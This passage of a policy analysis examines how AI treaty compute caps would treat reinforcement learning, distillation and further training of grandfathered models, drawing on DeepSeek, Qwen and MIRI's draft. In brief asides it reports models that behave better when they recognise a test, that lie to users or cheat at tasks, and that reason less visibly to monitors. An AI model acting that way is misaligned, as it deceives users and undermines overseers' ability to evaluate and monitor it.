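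Chip time gives a separate check on the original estimate. The online summary *DeepSeek R1* reproduces DeepSeek's figures for hours on Nvidia's H800 chips: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1. The total is 147,000 hours, or about $294,000 at $2 an hour. V3's pretraining took about 2.66 million hours. At the full speed Epoch AI gives for these chips, 101,000 hours would yield at most 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the original estimate cannot be right.

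| Basis of the estimate for R1-Zero | Compute | Share of V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's assumed 65,536 attempts per step | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | about 20% |
| DeepSeek's disclosed 512 attempts per step, same answer length | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | about 0.2% |
| DeepSeek's chip-hours, at 5–20% of peak speed | 2–7 × 10^22 FLOP | about 0.6–2.4% |

The last row seems the most trustworthy, since it doesn't depend on a guess about answer length. If it is right, a few per cent of the original compute doubled V3's score in competition mathematics. Using 10% more compute for pretraining would barely have changed the loss. The choice of estimate also affects whether the training would be legal under the MIRI draft, which would allow 10^23 FLOP for later training. Epoch AI's figure is six times that limit, while the chip-hour range falls within it. Even all 147,000 hours would come to between 0.3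 and 1 × 10^23 FLOP.

DeepSeek built R1 from the V3 base rather than from R1-Zero's weights. According to Epoch AI, it used outputs of R1-Zero to help fine-tune a fresh copy of the V3 base, ran RL on that copy, used the resulting model to write some 600,000 reasoning examples, and then went back to the V3 base to train it on those examples. A cumulative count that followed only the final model's weights would miss most of the RL compute, because DeepSeek did not carry forward the weights it was spent on. The count would leave out R1-Zero's 101,000 hours, which are more than two-thirds of the total, and part of the remainder. To include this compute, a rule has to explicitly cover the compute used to produce a model's training data.

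### How far the gains extend

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) is the largest public study of what happens when an owner uses ten times as much compute, which one model's history can't show. The paper is often called ScaleRL, after its training recipe. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Most of them compared design choices on a model with 8 billion parameters, changing one choice at a time and measuring accuracy on mathematics problems held back from training. The team then ran its best recipe for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero's run used, though on newer chips.

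Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R0 is the accuracy before RL, and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches as compute grows. C is the compute spent, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the long run, and it closely predicted the second half.

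A hypothetical model starts at 20% accuracy, with a ceiling of 60%, a halfway point of 5,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. It reaches 40% after 5,000 hours, about 56% after 50,000, and just under 60% after 500,000, so the last tenfold increase adds less than four points. An allowance set beyond the steep part of such a curve would hardly restrain the owner, who could get most of the gain within it.

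Khatri and colleagues found that most design choices changed only how quickly the model approached its performance ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter one, and overtook it with about a sixth of the RL compute. An owner whose model has plateaued may therefore be able to improve it further from the same base with a better training recipe. The study also measured mainly one kind of task, with one set of questions. New tasks have their own curves, so a company with enough new tasks may not see a general plateau for a long time.

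### RL's share of frontier training

When European legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. RL's share has grown since. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that the post-training budget for its V3.2 model exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining. xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with RL at the scale of pretraining, which would mean the two stages used roughly equal compute.

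Good figures for RL's share of frontier training compute in 2026 are lacking. Anthropic has given an upper bound on total training compute for most of that year's Claude models, but the bound doesn't show how much went to RL. Estimates that RL now takes half of frontier training compute, or a tenth, are extrapolated from a handful of disclosures that used different definitions. Some disclosures measure compute in chip-hours and others in operations, and RL's share looks larger in chip-hours.

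Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier RL arrived. The timing is consistent with RL causing the speed-up but doesn't prove it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify, since the tests concentrate on programming and mathematics.

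### New abilities or hidden ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL can create new abilities in a model or only makes it reliably use abilities the base model already had. The answer matters to drafters because it determines whether there is a limit to how capable RL can make an exempt base model.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the first view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained by RL did much better than their base models with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k rose into the tens and hundreds. On one mathematics test with a 32-billion-parameter model, the base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. They concluded that RL makes a model more likely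 to choose good lines of reasoning that the base model could already produce, but narrows the range of things it tries.

Both results can hold at once. If a base model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. RL that raises the per-attempt chance to 90% greatly improves the single-attempt score but barely changes pass@256. If the same training lowers the chance of solving another problem from 2% to zero, pass@256 falls.

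Critics replied that more attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right answer. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted a correct answer only if another model judged its reasoning sound, and found that RL's advantage then persisted at large k. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest solved problems by hand and found valid reasoning for most, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

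ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, tested whether earlier researchers had stopped training too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The starting model failed some puzzles however many attempts it made, and the trained model solved nearly all of them. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, training narrowed the range of problems it could solve, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The starting model was small and had already learned from R1's outputs, so the result may not carry over to a large frontier base model.

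Later work has narrowed the gap between the two camps. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model some invented operations on strings of text, then used RL to train it to combine two of them. The model could then combine more than two, which it had not done before. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems did not have this effect. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) built their training data from scratch so that they knew exactly what a model had seen. RL added real ability when the problems were just beyond what the model could already do and pretraining had given it at least some exposure to their ingredients, and little otherwise. The dispute is still young, but the best-supported account seems to be that RL teaches models to combine old skills into new ones.

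The pessimistic view of RL, that it can only bring out abilities a model already has, is more useful to a regulator dealing with a grandfathered base model. If this view is right, inspectors could estimate the ceiling in advance by having the base model attempt dangerous tasks several hundred times, then grant or refuse an exemption based on whether it ever succeeds. But if RL can combine skills into new ones, the base model's failure at those tasks is much less reassuring, and the regulator has to limit the RL itself.

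Even if the pessimistic view is right, RL can be harmful because it can make a model reliable enough to finish long tasks. If all 20 steps of a task must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task 12% of the time, while one with 99% reliability per step will finish it 82% of the time. The second model can't do any step that the first can't, but its owner can give it work that the first couldn't be trusted to finish. That reliability matters in the real world, where nobody can try a cyberattack or an experiment 256 times and keep only the attempt that worked.

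### Limits on pretraining loss

Rules that cover only pretraining would not limit large-scale reinforcement learning on an existing model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned in January 2025 that laws built around the scale of pretraining would miss gains from other methods. That warning still holds, although Caputo based it partly on the possibility that pretraining progress was stalling, and progress has since sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

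The data come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, measured on the company's own unpublished code. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. He sees text prediction as the source of a model's general intelligence, which other methods then put to use. Loss is also a practical measure because developers can calculate it before RL begins, and it doesn't reach a maximum as ordinary tests do.

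Two weeks later Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own figures. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists them beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Each company measured loss on its own text, so losses are comparable only within a company.

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
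|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points. For comparison, Anthropic's best released model gained 9.5 points between Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in the autumn. A limit of, say, 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

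Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. Some of the gap probably has other causes, since fine-tuning data also improved and o3 spends far longer on each answer. Pachocki's chart shows that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. From this, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, must have come after pretraining. The chart may have measurement problems, including a change in how the models split text into tokens, but the capability gap between the two models is so wide that a modest error in the loss figures wouldn't overturn the conclusion.

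This is the strongest evidence that an old base model can support years of improvement. In the same chart, however, the base models themselves have improved quickly since GPT-5.3, and an owner who had to keep a base from before the cutoff would miss those gains. RL could take an exempt model well past its abilities at the cutoff but still leave it behind what unrestricted developers would have built.

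Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make loss look worse than necessary. For example, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or add other training objectives, and still get a good model after RL. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing by doing this, whereas hiding capability in the finished product would cost it sales.

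Kaplan's third objection applies directly to grandfathered models. If only pretraining is limited, developers have a reason to run very heavy RL on smaller, cheaper base models, and even to include ordinary text prediction in what they call RL. He thinks this could be more dangerous than stronger pretraining. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of RL environments, which are sets of tasks and scores, and intense training magnifies a mistake in any of them. The company has traced some recent misbehaviour by its models to faulty environments.

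As evidence, Kaplan compared four Claude models that had similar post-training. In automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason, which weakens the evidence considerably. There is also a counterargument, since OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read.

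If a treaty froze an exempt model's pretraining but left RL unrestricted, the owner would have the incentive Kaplan describes to use RL heavily, because it would be the only permitted way to improve the model. But banning RL outright would stop developers from using it to make models safer. R1's last stage, for example, included training against a safety model built from 106,000 labelled examples. And if owners can include text prediction in an RL run, a rule that treats pretraining and RL differently will need inspectors who read the training code.

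The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still supports a limit on loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it good but weaker than other ways of slowing AI. They think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They see this as a reason to add further restrictions, and note that Pachocki himself listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's challenges. They also worry that unused improvements in method could accumulate while the limit holds, then all be applied at once if a developer breaks it or governments relax it.

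Their judgement about AI researchers is a forecast, and they offer no measurements to support it. If they are right, however, it undercuts the assumption that made exemptions acceptable, because a base model that is safe to leave in use today could become dangerous through RL alone.

Anthropic's own slowdown is structured like the limits in this dispute. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with progress on safety by then. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the delay as one of several voluntary first steps towards legislation. The delay covers pretraining, while smaller research continues. It does not by itself prevent Anthropic from running more RL on an unreleased model from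 November, which scores 186.3 on the company's capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

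## Distillation from an existing model into a new one

Distillation uses the grandfathered model to train a new one, whereas continued pretraining and RL change the grandfathered model itself. The exemption permits the owner to run the old model, so if the new model's training stays under the cap, even a strict limit on compute added to the old one would not cover distillation.

### Three ways to learn from a teacher

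The simplest method is to train the student on text the teacher has written. The developer has the teacher answer a large set of questions, throws away the wrong or unreadable answers, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. This doesn't require the teacher's weights, so a developer can do it with another company's model. It can also happen by accident. DeepSeek added no synthetic text to V3's pretraining data, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some of the web pages the company collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them.

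A second method uses the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, while ordinary training text reveals only which token actually came next. If a sentence begins "She poured the" and continues with "tea", the teacher might give tea 50%, coffee 30% and water 15%. A student that sees the whole list also learns that coffee would have been reasonable. Training minimises this quantity at each position:

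loss = − sum over all tokens a of p_T(a) × log p_S(a)

Here p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S is the student's. The developer needs the teacher's weights, or at least its full probabilities, so this method mainly suits developers who own the teacher or use an open model as the teacher.

In both methods the student studies text that it did not write, and it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this. The student writes an answer and the teacher grades every token of it. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) uses this grade:

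A = log p_T − log p_S, limited to the range from −1 to 1

If the student gave its chosen token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.9, the grade is about +0.6, and training makes that token more likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.1, the grade is −1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as a form of RL in which the teacher supplies the reward. Grading every token gives the student far more feedback than the single score per answer in ordinary RL.

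### What students have gained

DeepSeek compared distillation with RL on the same small base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science. It fine-tuned another copy, without any RL, on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, most of which were reasoning written by an intermediate version of R1.

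| Test | 32B model after RL | 32B model after distillation | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

Distillation did better on every test. It also worked on much smaller students. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, but only 33.8% in graduate-level science, against 49.9% for GPT-4o. A low cap would keep new models fairly small, and RL seems to need a strong base. Distillation gives a small model reasoning habits it would struggle to learn on its own.

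The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison between RL and on-policy distillation. Alibaba started both methods from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from a teacher's written answers. RL raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 42.0% to 52.9% with RL and to 60.3% with distillation. Distillation used about a tenth of the GPU-hours, but it required teachers that had already been trained, in this case larger Qwen3 models that had been through their own RL.

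### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when a developer with a fixed budget should distil a model and when it should pretrain one instead. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and their students learned only from the teachers' probabilities. They could predict a student's loss to within about 1% from the student's size, the number of tokens it trained on, and the teacher's loss, and the teacher's size mattered only through its effect on the teacher's loss.

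Given enough data or compute, ordinary training always caught up with distillation. Distillation was more efficient only if the student's budget was below a threshold, which rose with the student's size, and the teacher already existed or had other uses. If the developer had to train a teacher for just one student, and the teacher's compute was counted, ordinary training always gave the better result.

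A cap with an exemption pushes developers towards these conditions, because it limits the compute for training the student and leaves them with a teacher that is already trained. The same result also means that distillation doesn't save compute in general. The student takes less compute to train because it draws on the compute that went into the teacher before the cutoff.

The amount of compute that distillation saves varies. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for savings of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model in this way. DistilBERT's saving was about thirtyfold, so tenfold may be too low when the student can be slightly worse than its teacher.

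### Counting one student's compute

Busbridge and colleagues divide the cost of distillation into three parts. With the usual approximations, their formula is:

C = 6 × N_S × D + 2 × N_T × D + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, and D and D_T are the numbers of tokens they are trained on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher to produce probabilities for the student, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher.

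Suppose the owner of the 290-billion-parameter example model uses it to pretrain a 30-billion-parameter student on 5 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under MIRI's proposed cap. Running the teacher over the same text takes another 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times as much. The teacher's original training took 10^25 FLOP. The owner could store the teacher's probabilities and use them to train many students, so the teacher would have to process the text only once.

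The balance is different for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student because it only needed fine-tuning. The 804,745 examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion, and DeepSeek trained the student on them two or three times. Three passes take about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours to create the examples, or roughly 1 to 5 × 10^21 FLOP if the chips ran at 5–20% of their peak speed.

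| What the count includes | New 30B student, pretrained from scratch | DeepSeek's 32B student, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 9 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP |
| And the teacher's generation | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 4–8 × 10^21 FLOP |
| And the teacher's own training | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The widest count of compute for DeepSeek's student is about 1,300 times the narrowest. According to Epoch AI, policies typically count only the student's training run. The share of compute that a narrow count misses also depends on how much synthetic text the developer uses. Microsoft's phi-4 relied unusually heavily on such text, and Epoch AI estimates that generating it took about 25% as much compute as pretraining the model.

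The last column omits Alibaba's earlier pretraining of the Qwen base. Training a model with 32 billion parameters passes 10^24 FLOP after about 5.2 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained the next generation, Qwen3, on 36 trillion. DeepSeek's student would therefore almost certainly have needed its own exemption under the MIRI cap. If Alibaba trained every size of Qwen3 on the full dataset, the 8-billion-parameter student in the Qwen3 comparison would also have exceeded the cap, at about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

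A better test is Qwen3-4B, which on the same assumption took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP to pretrain and would have been legal. Alibaba then distilled larger Qwen3 models into it. With long reasoning, it scores 73.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which took almost four times as much pretraining compute, and 85.7% for Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model. In graduate-level science it scores only 55.9%, compared with 59.1% for V3 and 71.1% for the largest Qwen3 model. A student under a low cap can apparently learn much of its teacher's reasoning skill, but it has room for less of the teacher's knowledge.

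### The teacher as a ceiling

Students usually perform worse than their teachers, and the gap grows as the student gets smaller. *Solving Without Stopping* measured this by distilling Qwen3-8B on-policy into three smaller models. The table gives each student's average score on three mathematics tests as a share of the teacher's.

| Student | Answering directly | Reasoning at length |
|---|---|---|
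| 4 billion parameters | 92% | 76% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 74% | 46% |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 55% | 34% |

When reasoning at length, the smallest students often reached the right value early and then kept writing until they ran out of space. Once an answer had run on, the teacher almost never assigned much probability to stopping, so distillation didn't train the student to finish.

The student's prior ability set a second limit. In all 27 combinations of student, test and training method, the distilled student solved a smaller share of problems in a single attempt than it had solved in 32 or 48 attempts before distillation. At most an eighth of the improvement came from problems it had never solved before. Distillation in these runs mostly made the student reliable at things it could already do occasionally, much as Yue and colleagues argued that RL does. The 4-billion-parameter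 student was a partial exception, because the share of problems it could solve in many attempts on the hardest test rose from 40% to 70%.

Alibaba is more hopeful, concluding that distillation expands the range of problems a student can solve and RL does not. The share of AIME 2024 problems that its 8-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% after distillation but stayed at 90.0% after RL. However, the test has only 30 problems, so the difference is one problem. The gain on the 2025 test was also one problem.

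A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily produce a better student. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher eventually made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well. Researchers call this the capacity gap. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), two teachers with broadly similar scores were tested with the same student, and the one whose way of reasoning was closer to the student's gave consistently better results. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise concludes that the best teacher is one whose reasoning is advanced but still within the student's reach. The owner of a huge exempt model may therefore need one or more models of intermediate size to pass its abilities down, and under a low cap those models would also have to be exempt or fit under the cap.

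Distillation mainly makes existing capability cheaper and more widespread, and AI companies already use it for this reason. Meta, for example, used a larger model called Behemoth to help train the small and medium models in its Llama 4 series. A treaty that aims only to stop anyone passing the present frontier could tolerate a good deal of distillation. The practice is more worrying if the teacher has a dangerous ability, since a student that can run on a few chips is much harder to track. Busbridge and colleagues warn that small, capable models reduce the resources that bad actors need.

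### A teacher with more time per problem

The owner can get past the limit that the teacher's ability sets on the student by having the teacher attempt each problem many times. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt. With 64 attempts per problem, its most common answer is right for 86.7% of them, and at least one attempt is right for 90.0%. If a program can check the answers, the owner can keep the correct attempts and train a student on those. The student then learns from better work than the teacher usually produces, and it can become the teacher for the next round.

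Nearly all the compute in such a round goes into generation. R1 generates about 8,800 tokens of reasoning per problem on recent mathematics contests. At that length, 64 attempts at each of 100,000 problems would take roughly 8 × 10^21 FLOP, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 4N FLOP per generated token. Training a 32-billion-parameter student once on a single correct solution to each problem takes less than 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Counting only the student's training would therefore miss about 98% of the compute used in the round.

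One round of distillation can turn an occasional success into a dependable one, as RL does. Another round improves on this only if the student now sometimes solves problems that its teacher never solved, because otherwise there is no new material to train on. A weak teacher also gains little from the extra time. On AIME, a majority vote over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

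While developing R1, DeepSeek twice went back to the V3 base model and trained a fresh copy on the previous version's correct answers, so R1's development is a small test of repeated distillation.

| Test | R1-Zero | First copy, after RL | Second copy, before RL | R1 (second copy, after RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese competition mathematics) | 88.1% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
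| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |

The second copy beat its teacher on all five tests before it had any RL, so a student can outperform a teacher of the same size. The margins were modest, though, and some of the improvement may have come from other examples in the data. Over the whole process, programming improved a lot, AIME barely moved, and the other two scores fell. DeepSeek was also trying to make the model's output readable, which it found reduced performance somewhat, so these scores don't isolate the effect of distillation. Still, they show little sign that the gains compound.

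Alibaba saw a similar result when it fine-tuned its 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to also give quick answers. The training mixture included the model's own filtered reasoning to protect an existing skill, but the AIME 2024 score fell from 83.8% to 81.9%. Alibaba suspects that the broader training caused the drop.

People take repeated cycles seriously because of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which became stronger by learning from its own searches. DeepSeek tried a similar method for R1 and gave it up. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and DeepSeek could not train a model to judge partial answers well enough to guide the search. Other developers may still be able to make the method work.

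Newer methods aim to exceed the teacher's performance in other ways. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes self-distillation, in which one copy of a model is given the solution to a problem, or feedback on an attempt, and grades another copy that isn't. The teacher's advantage comes from this extra information, so no larger model is necessary. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) proposes ExOPD, which extrapolates from the teacher's feedback to try to make the student better than the teacher. It can use a copy of the teacher from before RL, which the owner of a grandfathered model would probably still have.

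Like RL, all of these cycles work best on tasks with checkable answers. A low cap also limits them, because every new student has to start from a base much smaller or less trained than the exempt model. DeepSeek concluded from its own comparison that distillation is economical, but that further advances may need stronger base models and larger-scale RL. An owner who wanted to advance the frontier would therefore probably do better to train the exempt model on its own best answers, which would add to that model's training compute.

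## A separate limit for later training in treaty drafts

A cap needs a rule for what owners may still do to exempt models. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI limits each run of further training on an old model to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. How strict this limit is depends on several of the draft's fifteen articles taken together.

### How the draft classifies training

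Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, including pretraining, fine-tuning, RL and self-play. Post-training normally means a run that comes after a model's pretraining, but the article also counts all training of a model created before the agreement as post-training, whatever the method. An owner therefore can't claim the higher limit for an old model by calling the work pretraining.

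Article IV then sets the limits:

| Size of one run | Pretraining a new model | Any training of an old model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | no approval needed | no approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | approval needed | approval needed |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | approval needed | forbidden |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | forbidden | forbidden |

As worded, the lower limit also applies to post-training of new models, although the commentary explains that it was written with old models in mind. A developer building a new model could partly avoid the lower limit by doing RL early, because Article II counts RL as pretraining if it comes before any specialised training.

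The definitions leave some cases open. If a model is half-trained on the day the agreement takes effect, it has presumably been "created" already, so its owner could finish training it only in runs of up to 10^23 FLOP. It's less clear whether an old model counts as new if its owner doubles the number of parameters and resumes training. If it does, the limit is ten times higher. A student distilled from an old model is clearly new and gets the higher limit.

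### Why the limit is 10^23 FLOP

The argument that governments can prevent heavy modification of public models, but not their use, is a reason to have a limit, though not a reason to set it at 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues don't derive the figure from any estimate of what post-training achieves, and they describe the draft's numbers as best guesses that need more study. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around $1 million, so a run at the 10^23 limit would cost roughly $100,000.

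MIRI states the two bets behind the other thresholds. The first is that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins, and the second is that secret research afterwards won't make 10^22 FLOP enough. The exemption requires a third bet, which MIRI doesn't state, that 10^23 FLOP of extra training can't make the best existing model dangerous. That bet seems harder to defend because the training starts from a much stronger model.

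Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for numerical caps. The treaty limited each American and Soviet underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons, but it did not limit the number of tests. A per-test limit works for bombs because two 100-kiloton tests don't produce a 200-kiloton weapon, but a model keeps what it learned in one training run when the next begins.

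### Successive runs

None of the fifteen articles requires the compute of separate runs to be added together, so a developer could stay within the limit by splitting a run. For example, the two phases of DeepSeek's continued pretraining of V3.1 took about 1.4 × 10^23 and 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The longer phase exceeds the limit on its own, but if DeepSeek had split that phase in half, all three runs would have been within the limit.

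An inspector could object that stopping a run and starting it again doesn't make two runs, and the phrase "any computational process" somewhat supports this. The objection is persuasive when an owner pauses overnight and resumes with the same code and data, but much weaker when the owner returns six months later with different data. The draft has no test for where one run ends.

The draft requires advance approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP. The developer must first give the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical authority. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both be present at the site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The technical body can later ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the model's abilities look worrying.

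An owner who wanted to add 10^24 FLOP in ten maximum-size runs would need ten approvals from each of two rival governments. In practice that might be a tighter limit than any formula, but it depends entirely on discretion. The inspectors don't have to consider how much training a model has already received, and the required report needn't include the model's training history, though the technical body may ask for more documents. A government that wanted approval for its own companies' runs might also be reluctant to refuse the other side's.

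The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an alternative version of *Article IV* with the same limits but weaker checks. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, although the authority can extend the period as often as it likes. The website version also has no list of permitted techniques. The authority would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation, so other governments couldn't do the addition themselves.

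The draft requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. According to Scher and colleagues' figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100-class chips performs that many operations in about 100 seconds. Ten runs just under the threshold would take 17 minutes and together use nearly as much compute as the draft allows for one large run. A hundred would take under three hours. Inspectors would probably notice, because Article VII puts large groups of chips under continuous monitoring. The technical body can also restrict connections between chips to make training difficult. But inspectors would be watching for prohibited training, and nothing in the draft clearly prohibits a hundred small runs.

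Groups of up to 16 H100 chips may stay outside the monitored sites. One such group would take about 73 days to reach a total of 10^23 FLOP in ten small runs. This is probably a minor gap for the largest exempt models, since 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to train all the parameters of a trillion-parameter model in the usual way.

The missing rule would be easy to write. The technical body could ask for each model's training history and count earlier runs towards the limit. Article III already lets it propose changes to technical definitions. Deciding what the count should include is harder.

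### Generated text

The draft doesn't state whether the compute used to generate text during RL counts. Under the draft's definitions it probably should, because a run is a whole process, FLOP measure the operations done, and the listed examples include self-play, which is largely generation. A developer could still argue that only the weight changes count, since only they optimise the parameters. That reading could leave most of a run's compute uncounted.

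A bigger problem is that an owner can save text from ordinary use and train on it later, and only the training counts as a run. Training V3 for three passes over the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek prepared for R1 would take about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, too little to need approval.

For larger runs, inspectors see all the training data, and the list of permitted techniques covers ways of generating data as well as training algorithms. Inspectors could refuse data that took a huge amount of generation to produce, but no rule requires them to count the compute used to generate it as part of the run. The sample disclosure in Larsen and Dean's separate plan for limiting companies' research compute is closer to the necessary record. It shows what share of compute goes to serving customers, and how much of that share produces outputs the company then trains on.

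### The case for allowing some training

A ban on all later training would be simpler to enforce and would close most of these gaps. The argument against it is that models need maintenance. Scher and colleagues point out that people can still easily trick frontier models into giving harmful answers, and that some models lie to users or cheat at tasks. Their agreement might last for decades. If nobody could change the weights in that time, these faults would remain, and attackers who found a new way past a model's safeguards could keep using it. Models also go out of date. A model that gives legal advice or writes software needs to know about changes in the law or in software libraries.

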